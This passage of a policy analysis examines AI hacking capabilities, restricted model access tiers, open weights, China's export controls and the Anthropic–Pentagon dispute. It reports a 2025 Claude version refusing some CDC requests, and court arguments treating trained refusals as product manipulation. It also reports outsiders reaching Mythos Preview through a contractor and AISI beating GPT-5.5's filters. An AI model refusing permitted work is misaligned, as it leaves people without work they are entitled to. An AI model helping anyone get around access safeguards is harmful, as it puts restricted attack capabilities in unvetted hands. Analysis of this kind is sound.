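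Filtering an open model's training data has a similar effect for one skill. K3.1 Pro came out 99 days after the previous model, assuming that was Kimi K3. If the hacking score had risen evenly over that period, the 9.5 points that Moonshot gave up would equal about 16 days of progress. Scores don't rise evenly, especially near the top of a test, so the time Moonshot gained could be several times longer, though it is still likely to be weeks or months.

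Given the lag, customers excluded by a regional ban lose only the newest abilities. The teacher in Chengdu who can't open a Claude account can use Kimi K3.1 Pro, and a three-month delay hardly matters for lesson plans.

### China's draft export controls

A government can act before a model is public. On 16 October 2026 China proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its list of controlled exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that companies would need a licence to export the parameters and private know-how of a large model that passes any one of three thresholds:

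- training that took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, about five times as many as the largest Chinese models so far
- at least 2 trillion parameters, which four Chinese models had reached
- a place in the world's top ten on measures such as performance, safety or use.

The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes the rule more narrowly, as covering only models that pass a threshold and were trained on "important data", a Chinese legal term for information that could endanger national security or public safety if leaked. On this reading, an ordinary large model trained without such data might not need a licence.

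China's proposed export controls on AI would exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. The commerce ministry also promised automatic licences for open-source development, so that exports could go ahead once a company had registered them, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. The rules would not cover access to hosted models through websites and apps.

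The exemption accepts that no government can undo a release, but ChinaTalk points out that it also gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rule becomes final. Moonshot published the parameters of K3.1 Pro, a model in the 3-trillion class, on 4 November, 11 days before the public consultation closed. The timing may have had nothing to do with the draft, but by the ministry's description the controls would no longer apply to that model. Companies could also avoid the controls by designing models with just under 2 trillion parameters.

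Since October, China has required companies to register exports of the listed technologies in advance. If it later refused licences for the strongest models, the lag would grow for everyone outside China who relies on them, including people with no interest in misuse.

### Who gains from open weights

Those people have good reasons to want open models. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, writes that Indian businesses can run the models on their own machines, keep their data there, adapt the models to their work and control the cost. Competition from Chinese open models has also put pressure on American companies' prices. And a foreign company or government can't suddenly cut off a hospital or ministry from a model it has downloaded, the way Ukraine's drone crews were cut off from fast Starshield connections in October 2026.

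Open weights also help outside researchers, who can retrain a model, look inside it and publish what they find without asking its developer. O'Brien and colleagues released their own models so that others could do this. Researchers studying a hosted model are mostly limited to the tests its developer allows.

The main argument against releasing open models is that nobody can undo a release. The Decoder reports that UK AISI warned that the growing hacking skills of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". A developer who learns that an open model is more dangerous than expected can only make the next one safer.

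The balance between these considerations depends on the ability in question. In biology, a developer could probably remove much of the dangerous knowledge from a model before publishing it and keep nearly all the benefits, using under 1 per cent of the computing power for the removal. Hacking knowledge cannot yet be removed with so little loss. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations to inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention, but the material it removed from K3.1 Pro would have made the model better at this work.

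## AI models that find software flaws, and their restricted release

Developers who can't remove hacking skill from a model without making it a worse programmer can still choose who uses it. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI did this with their strongest hosted models, releasing versions that block most hacking work to the public and giving vetted security teams versions that do it. A model that finds software flaws cheaply can also find them in a console, phone or robot, so whether this restriction holds affects how well the locks on those devices hold.

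### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Its researchers had used the model to find thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model found nearly all of the flaws without human steering.

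Anthropic first gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million in usage credits. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, each of which first had to meet its security requirements. The new organisations included NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

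Outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview within two weeks of its launch. On 21 April Bloomberg reported that members of a private online group interested in unreleased AI models had been using the model regularly. Fortune (2026) reports that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's location using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company. The group reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access extended beyond the contractor's systems.

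This was mostly proxy access. Nobody is reported to have copied the model's parameters, so Anthropic could shut the intruders out. But they still had access when Bloomberg published its story, even though the service had only about 50 legitimate customers. Vetting customers evidently doesn't help much if a contractor's employee can let others in.

### Identity checks and tiers of access

OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added higher tiers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Individuals must show government identification. Since 1 September they must also log in with a passkey held on a physical device or return to ordinary access, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Organisations may have to describe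 their security work and how they plan to use the model, and OpenAI does not approve applications automatically.

The passkey makes a stolen password useless, but it can't stop an approved user from running requests for someone else. OpenAI says in *Request Daybreak Access*, a page for business applicants, that it does not expect its checks to prevent all misuse.

OpenAI also used the programme to release GPT-6 Astra in stages. In September it said that the model would be widely available but that only trusted testers would initially get its strongest hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Before the release, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level, which a model reaches if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help.

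In October Anthropic merged Glasswing with a broader scheme for security professionals and created three access tiers. The table shows how Claude Opus 5.5 performed in 50 trials of multi-stage attacks under the two lower tiers and under ordinary access, as reported in Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026).

| Access | Who can get it | Trials blocked | Trials completed |
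|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | any customer | 50 | 0 |
| Defense | security teams, open-source maintainers, researchers with a record of reporting flaws | 46 | 4 |
| Red Team | organisations that carry out authorised test attacks | 0 | 34 |

The highest tier, Specialized Access, is for a few organisations that test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Anthropic reviews those applicants together with the US government.

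The filters treated the tiers very differently, but the test did not measure how well they would resist jailbreak attempts. The test also shows how valuable a Red Team account would be to an outsider, since the filters interrupted none of the trials on that tier. Anthropic keeps users' data to watch for misuse and limits the tier to organisations, which excludes individual researchers, including those who do the same work as a testing firm.

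### How long the skill stayed scarce

The UK's AISI tested Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a weakly defended company network. It was the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in three of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second and performed at a similar level overall, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. GPT-5.5 was available to the public, and AISI's experts beat its filters in six hours.

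Anthropic itself released a comparable model, Fable 5, to the public on 9 June, 63 days after it announced Mythos Preview. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Fable 5 was the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, but Anthropic sent cybersecurity questions to an older model. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, stayed restricted.

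Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to both models. Anthropic disabled them for all customers (Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*), presumably because it could not sort its users by nationality. The government relaxed the order at the end of June, and Fortune reports that access to Fable 5 returned worldwide. For 18 days, nobody outside the company, including the defenders, could officially use either model.

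Open-weight models are a better measure of when the skill becomes available to anyone. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in April, and Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 in July on what appears to be the same test. If the usual lag of six to seven months in hacking ability held, open models would have caught up with Mythos Preview in October or November. But AISI cautions that past lags don't predict whether open models will repeat Mythos Preview's unusually large jump.

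The security expert Bruce Schneier doubts that Mythos had much of a lead to protect. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, he calls it "just not true" that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, and objects that Anthropic won't release the details. Anthropic conceded that many public models could already find large numbers of flaws. But Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. Some of that increase may reflect a more thorough search. Mythos's lead was clearest in carrying out a whole attack, the skill that most justified the restriction.

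### The price of breaking in

AISI spent five months building a harder test, Zero Energy. It simulates a company network with stronger security controls and no planted way in, and the institute predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In December AISI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had solved it in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did not solve it in any attempt.

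The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168, compared with $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. These sums cover the use of the model, not the staff and equipment a real attacker might need.

The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the models' safeguards were off and nobody was actively defending the network. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* adds that a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though no login credentials. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break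 into any hardened organisation. He also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

Tests on real software and hardware are closer to the problem of breaking a device lock. In tests of this kind by the security company Irregular, GPT-6 Astra solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 30 per cent of the medium ones and 39 per cent of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved between 14 and 17 per cent at each level. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also reports that neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". The best-built locks may therefore still be out of reach, although models are improving fast. In February AISI estimated that the length of security task a model could complete with 80 per cent reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, nearly a sixfold increase each year. Newer models have exceeded that trend, according to Help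 Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

#### The PHP flaws

AI-assisted audits can find serious flaws in widely used software. One example is PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70 per cent of websites. On 21 October 2026 its developers shipped emergency fixes for two critical flaws, which researchers had reported after audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026).

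TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that word of the flaws leaked early, and that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but according to SC Media UK, there was no known mass exploitation. The defenders seem to have acted in time, but users of this software could install a repair within days, and few robot or drone owners follow security news as closely as the people who run the BBC's website.

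### What the cryptographic findings mean for signed code

AI models have also found weaknesses in cryptography, which could threaten device locks more directly. Anyone who could work out a maker's private signing key from the public key in its devices could sign their own software, and every device that trusted the key would accept it. The public key used for the first check is normally fixed in the chip, so the maker could not replace it on devices already sold. A weakness in the mathematics could expose the private key even if the maker had made no mistake, whereas Sony's PlayStation 3 key was exposed by the company's own error.

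Three findings in the second half of 2026 bear on this:

- **July:** Anthropic's researchers used Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and to improve attacks on a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither result affected systems in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).
- **Early November:** Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by experts, had found two weaknesses in the old 1024-bit form of RSA, a common method for signatures and encryption. One bypasses older protections on digital signatures, and the other concerns breaking such keys in bulk, according to a summary on the news site Digg.
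- **5 December:** Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods.

None of these findings shows that anyone can forge signatures for a current console, phone or robot. DeepMind's work matters for devices that still rely on 1024-bit RSA keys. The December announcement could concern signatures, encryption or both, and outsiders can't tell which devices, if any, it affects. According to Bloomingbit, the Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, which uses longer keys.

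OpenAI and Anthropic said there was no immediate threat to the public, although the US National Security Agency called the discoveries a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*. The weaknesses do not affect the US post-quantum standards, which are newer algorithms meant to resist quantum computers. The two companies plan to move their systems to those standards by the first half of 2027. Apple, Google and Microsoft are among the companies that support a faster switch, according to Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

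The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), said in July that there could not be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the move to new algorithms was already under way. This is true of websites and servers, which can change algorithms, but less so of a robot bought today and used for ten years. If the robot's chip can check only an older kind of signature at start-up, no update can make it check a newer one.

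Errors in the programs that check signatures are a more immediate danger than weaknesses in the mathematics. Mythos Preview found such an error in wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use. The error let an attacker forge certificates and pose as a bank's website, but the library's developers could fix it with a patch.

### What cheap searches do to a lock

In the cost condition, AI mainly reduces F, the cost of finding a bypass. In the earlier invented example, each user could pay up to $70 towards the search, so a $500,000 search needed about 7,143 users. If AI reduces the search cost to $5,000, 72 users are enough. At $50, one owner can pay for the whole search and still gain.

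Repairs also deter less when searching for flaws is cheap. When a search cost $500,000, a single repair made the bypass too expensive for 10,000 users. At $5,000 a search, each user's share is 50 cents, so the group could pay for almost 140 searches before the bypass stopped being worthwhile. Designs that resist "break once, break everywhere" also protect less. If an army captured 10,000 robots that each needed a separate bypass, the searches would cost $5 billion at $500,000 each and $50 million at $5,000 each.

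Nobody has shown that the cost of finding flaws has fallen this far for devices. The $168 run was an attack on a simulated office network, not a robot. The closest public example is the limited Switch 2 jailbreak that Hajhamid developed with Codex.

AI that makes software flaws easier to find should weaken some locks much more than others. The lock on the Unitree G1's movements, which three researchers deciphered in two weeks, depends almost entirely on the human labour needed to break it, and AI is reducing that labour. The Xbox One, which lasted twelve years, had a boot ROM with apparently no bugs for a model to find. AI could help plan a power-supply attack like Gaasedelen's, but someone would still have to solder wires to each console.

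### Makers can search first

Makers can use the same models to find flaws before they sell a product. They have the source code, while an attacker may have to work from encrypted firmware. Between April and July 2026, Glasswing's partners used Mythos models to find at least 129,000 verified flaws in their own systems.

Finding flaws is now much easier than fixing them. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects, who had patched 75. Schneier considered this strange, but Anthropic pointed out that most of the reports were recent and some patches go unannounced. Some maintainers, many of them volunteers, had asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies repairing their own code did better, using a public model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. A robot maker can patch its own software the same way, but it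 may have to wait for volunteers to repair the open-source parts.

The advantage also depends on who gets the models. Apple and Microsoft, which make phones and consoles, were among Glasswing's first partners. Anthropic does not sell to Chinese-owned companies, so DJI and Unitree can't officially use Claude to check their products. They can use Chinese models, which are some months behind. A restriction meant to keep these tools from attackers may therefore leave flaws in the most common drones and robot dogs unfixed for longer.

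A maker's search for flaws is also limited by the model it uses. Suppose a robot's software has 40 exploitable flaws and the maker finds and repairs 36 before release. An attacker with the same model will probably find mostly flaws the maker has already repaired, but one with next year's model may find the remaining four. The maker can run the newer model too and send out repairs if the robot takes updates, but the robot stays vulnerable if the flaw is in the boot ROM or the maker has gone out of business.

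The NCSC advises organisations to fix flaws within hours and to disconnect old systems that they can't patch. This makes sense against strangers on the internet, but it does little for a lock meant to restrain a device's owner, who can decline the update. Makers can give owners a reason to install it, as Sony does with new games. A soldier with a captured robot has no such reason, and can wait for an AI model that is better at finding flaws.

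## Governments and police as customers for restricted AI

A developer that distrusts a security researcher can close the researcher's account, and the researcher can do little about it. A government is harder to restrict because it has a large budget and can punish a supplier as well as stop buying from it. In 2026, the US Department of Defense moved to bar Anthropic from military work after the company refused to drop two limits on the use of Claude.

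### How vendors restrict governments, and how governments respond

The easiest option for a vendor is to put the limit in its terms of use, as Boston Dynamics does when it forbids police to arm its Spot robot. This works only if the vendor finds out about a breach. A vendor can also refuse to build or sell a product or feature, which needs no monitoring because the customer never has it to misuse. Technical limits, such as a model's trained refusals, act on each request but may also block legitimate work. Finally, the vendor can withdraw the service, usually after the misuse has happened.

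Governments can make unrestricted use a condition of every contract. They can also compel companies by law, in the United States mainly through the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private companies to meet national defence needs. A government can also buy from a rival with looser terms or build its own system. An agency can do the latter cheaply by running an open-weight model, if it can accept one some months behind the best.

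### The two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the company's terms for military users were looser than those for the public and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

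In the autumn of 2025, during talks about a new military AI platform, the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace all its limits with permission for "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put a similar clause in every contract for AI services. *When the court said Orwellian* quotes his strategy as also calling for models "free from usage policy constraints". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining limits but kept two.

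In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), gave different reasons for restricting AI's use in surveillance and in fully autonomous weapons. He argued that surveillance law had fallen behind the technology. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble these scattered records into a picture of anyone's life. He objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a human, though he thought such weapons might one day prove critical for defence.

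The Pentagon held that the law already set the limits and that a supplier should not add its own. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that its concerns were "understandable", but that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. His spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", or in weapons that operate without human involvement, the Maryland radio station WFMD reported.

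Even if the Pentagon did not want to do either thing, one reason the two sides could not agree is that they seem to have meant different things by surveillance. Parnell was talking about something illegal, while Amodei's main example was buying data, which is legal. A promise to obey the law would therefore not have covered the case that worried Anthropic most.

Anthropic and the Pentagon also disagreed about who would decide in an emergency. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but an officer could hardly plan an operation that relied on an exception the company might refuse.

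### From an ultimatum to a ban

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. Otherwise, he said, the Pentagon would either designate the company a "supply chain risk", which would exclude it from defence work, or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. An official had already told Axios that Anthropic would "pay a price for forcing our hand", according to Scientific American.

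Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others that depended on it. Hegseth then announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic", even activity unrelated to defence.

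The formal letter that followed was much narrower. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that it applied only to the use of Claude as a direct part of military contracts. He offered to keep supplying the Pentagon at nominal cost until it could switch. Anthropic still told the court that the government's measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars if they took full effect. The government pointed out that the company's valuation had risen.

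Amodei called the two threats contradictory because one treated Claude as a danger and the other treated it as essential. They are not quite contradictory, since an army that depends on a product has more reason to worry that its supplier might withhold it. That worry would justify finding a second supplier, but it does not explain why a company that makes boots for the army should have to stop using Claude in its accounts department.

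### What Anthropic could see and change

Anthropic had less control over the Pentagon's Claude than over an ordinary customer's. It had delivered the models to the department or its contractors instead of running them itself, and it could not read the department's prompts. The military version recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores and the system couldn't block anything. The company also couldn't alter a delivered model or shut it down. In her order, Judge Rita Lin therefore described the usage policy as "a purely contractual limit".

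On 17 March Michael, speaking for the Pentagon, told the court that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during a military operation. A week later he dropped this claim and wrote only about the risk that Anthropic might train future versions to behave differently. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before using it, and Lin found nothing in the record to explain why those tests would miss such a change.

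The worry about future versions had some basis, however. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners worked to fix the problem. Nobody had acted maliciously, but the refusals came from the model itself, so the agency could not ignore them as it could have ignored a contract. A developer that strongly objects to a use can turn a contractual limit into a technical one the next time it trains a model.

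A question about a real operation added to the distrust. An Anthropic executive had asked a software supplier about Claude's use in an operation abroad, which press reports identified as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Michael thought the executive was questioning whether the use was proper. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to it, and the record shows no attempt to stop it. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude, so asking a contractor was one of the few ways it could learn anything, but the question alone alarmed the Pentagon.

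### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in San Francisco and Washington on the same day in March because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. The courts each ruled on one of the laws and reached opposite results.

| | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | a 2010 military procurement law, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
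| Who poses the risk | an "adversary" | "any person" |
| Reason found for the measures | retaliation for public criticism | refusal of a contract term |
| Decision | for Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | for the Pentagon, 25 September 2026 |

Lin, the San Francisco judge, accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another AI supplier. She ruled that the wider measures violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process, and that a law aimed at sabotage did not apply to the company. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote after Hegseth announced the result. On 4 March, two days after calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here". Lin treated the email as further evidence that the security rationale was a pretext.

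In April the Washington court refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. It weighed the financial harm to one company against having judges manage the Pentagon's AI supply "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one.

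The 2018 law covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to disrupt its function. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic does this deliberately whenever it trains Claude to refuse a task. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges did not doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why". They found it reasonable for the Pentagon to worry that a defence system running on Claude might "fail to engage" when needed.

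Katsas also rejected the claim of retaliation. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints his argument, which rests on the order of events. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a large contract in 2025 and kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on the subject in January 2026. The Pentagon acted only when Amodei refused the contract term. This argument explains well why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but it is weaker at explaining Hegseth's order that contractors drop all business with Anthropic, which was not before Katsas's court.

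In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote that Congress meant to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage. Under the majority's reading, she warned, a contractor must agree to the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Her objection extends to all the leading American developers, since each trains its models to refuse some requests and so "manipulates" its product in the majority's sense. The law would still require the Pentagon to find a national security risk, but courts rarely second-guess such findings.

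### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Trump's order. By its own published account, OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes but ruled out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. The contract tied these limits largely to existing law and policy. OpenAI would also keep its models in the cloud and run its own safety checks on them.

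In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safety arrangements "safety theater". He apologised for the memo's tone and said it did not reflect his considered views. His criticism has some merit on surveillance, because a limit tied to existing law does not clearly stop the government from analysing data it can legally buy. But if OpenAI described the arrangement accurately, it kept more technical control over the Pentagon's use than Anthropic had. A company that runs the safety checks can block a request, whereas Anthropic could only have sued over a breach, and might not have learned of one.

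The Pentagon accepted these terms, which suggests that it objected less to the limits themselves than to a supplier setting limits stricter than the law. Hegseth had a replacement for Claude within hours, which shows how little one company's refusal can achieve when a comparable rival is willing to sell.

### The position in December 2026

The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. Contractors may use Claude for other work, and the Washington ruling does not stop other federal agencies from using it. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. On 18 November the government urged them to refuse, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

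On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the D.C. Circuit's judges would probably take Anthropic's case. The court had not yet announced a decision. In three major cases since 2018, it had reversed pro-executive rulings by its own panels.

Meanwhile, parts of the government kept working with the company it had blacklisted. By April, the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying Anthropic's Mythos model, according to news reports cited in Lin's order. A purchasing ban is evidently hard to maintain when the buyer badly wants what the supplier sells.

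### Microsoft and Israeli military intelligence

In August 2025 the *Guardian*, working with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft's terms forbid the use of its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry.

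Microsoft learned of this from the *Guardian*. An earlier review, announced in May, had found no evidence that the Israeli military was using Microsoft's technology to harm people in Gaza. After the newspaper's report, Microsoft opened another review. It had promised to keep the customer's files private, so it examined its own accounts, emails and other business records instead. These supported parts of the report, showing how much storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands and that it was using AI services. Smith thanked the newspaper, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not get under its privacy commitments.

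Microsoft could therefore see roughly how much of the service the unit used and where, but not what it was storing. Because Microsoft still ran the service, it could switch parts off once it had evidence. Anthropic could not have done this with a model already on Pentagon systems. But the *Guardian* reported that the unit had moved its data out of the Dutch data centre within days of the August article and, according to sources, planned to use Amazon's cloud. If so, the withdrawal inconvenienced the unit and deprived it of a supplier but did not end the surveillance.

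The Israeli government also had much less power over Microsoft than the US government had over Anthropic. It could switch to another vendor, but it could not tell thousands of American companies to stop buying from Microsoft. A vendor takes its greatest risk when it restricts its own government, as SpaceX would if it defied a White House order about satellite terminals.

### Face recognition for the police

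Face recognition software compares a photograph of an unknown person with a database of known faces and returns the closest matches. On 10 June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Amazon announced that it would not let police use its version, Rekognition, for a year. It said it hoped this would give Congress time to pass suitable rules. Organisations that search for missing children and trafficking victims could still use the software. Congress passed no such law, and in May 2021 Amazon extended the ban until further notice.

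The day after Amazon's announcement, Microsoft said it would not sell face recognition to US police until there was a national law governing it. In May 2024 it changed the terms of Azure OpenAI Service, through which customers use OpenAI's models, to forbid face recognition by or for US police departments. A separate rule forbade police anywhere to use the service for real-time face recognition on mobile cameras, such as body cameras. Police outside the United States could still use it for some other kinds of face recognition, although people there have the same reasons to fear a false match.

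These decisions kept two very large companies out of part of the police market. Like the robot makers' pledge against weapons, they did not bind other companies, so the technology remained available. Clearview AI, for example, had built its business on charging police to search photographs it collected from the internet.

#### Searches through another department

Some cities passed their own bans, which apply whichever company makes the software. San Francisco barred its police from using face recognition in 2019, and Austin, Texas, did the same in 2020. In May 2024 the *Washington Post* reported, from police documents, that officers in both cities had asked other departments to run searches for them. Austin's police had received the results of at least 13 searches from a neighbouring department, some of which appeared to produce matches. San Francisco's had asked outside agencies for at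 least five searches, none of which produced a match. A San Francisco police spokesman said the requests broke the city's rules and that the department had not authorised them.

To get this proxy access, the officer only had to send a photograph to a colleague in a town with no ban. The software company would have seen an ordinary search by a legitimate customer. It could have required the searcher to name the department that wanted the result, and refused requests from cities with bans. But an officer willing to help a colleague break the rules could enter a false name.

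Even so, 13 known searches in about four years is very few for a city of nearly a million people. If the records are anywhere near complete, Austin's ban prevented most of the searches its police would otherwise have made. It did much less to protect the people officers most wanted to identify from photographs. The breaches came to light through the same documents, which is an advantage public agencies have over secret ones, since nobody can expect to get the prompts in a classified military system through a public records request.

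### May a company refuse a lawful use?

The strongest argument for the government is accountability, because voters can remove a president but not the chief executive of an AI company. Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, said in April that military authority belonged to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected to a supplier that takes the business and then "reserves control over lawful military uses", because this leaves commanders unsure what the product will do.

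That uncertainty is a real problem, and a vendor can reduce it by stating its limits before the sale, as Anthropic did. The two limits were in its terms when the Pentagon first bought Claude, and the department later changed its own requirements. Thayer's argument would be much stronger against a supplier that imposed a new limit during a war without warning, as happened to Ukraine's drone crews in October 2026.

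The appeal to elected government also assumes that the different parts of government agree. In Austin and San Francisco, the elected councils imposed the limit and their own police evaded it. A software company that refused searches for those departments would have been enforcing the voters' decision. In the Pentagon dispute, Congress had never voted on whether the military should use AI to analyse purchased records of Americans' movements. Such a use could be lawful only because no law prohibited it.

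Amazon's moratorium supports the claim that law lags behind technology. The company asked for rules, waited a year and got none. But slow lawmaking doesn't mean that companies will set good limits themselves. Microsoft's first review of its Israeli contracts missed what journalists later found, and a company can drop a voluntary limit whenever a new contract is worth enough. A company may also set limits that most citizens would reject. Someone who welcomes Anthropic's refusal to support mass surveillance might be appalled by a supplier that refused on principle to help defend an ally.

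Amodei's safety objection to autonomous weapons will weaken if models become reliable enough, and he has offered to work with the Pentagon on improving their reliability. His objection to surveillance will grow stronger as models improve, because they can extract more from the same records for less money. A supplier that bases a limit on reliability should therefore say what evidence would lead it to lift the limit, so that a temporary technical judgment does not become a permanent policy that nobody voted for.

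Both sides accept that a company may decline to sell and that a government may buy elsewhere, but they disagree about whether the government may also punish the refusal. In October, 17 former national security officials, who had served under both parties, told the appeals court that the ruling would discourage developers from building safeguards at all. They wrote that no company can promise safe development "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation" (MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). Employees of OpenAI and Google, writing in a personal capacity, also filed a brief supporting Anthropic, although their employers stood to gain from its exclusion.
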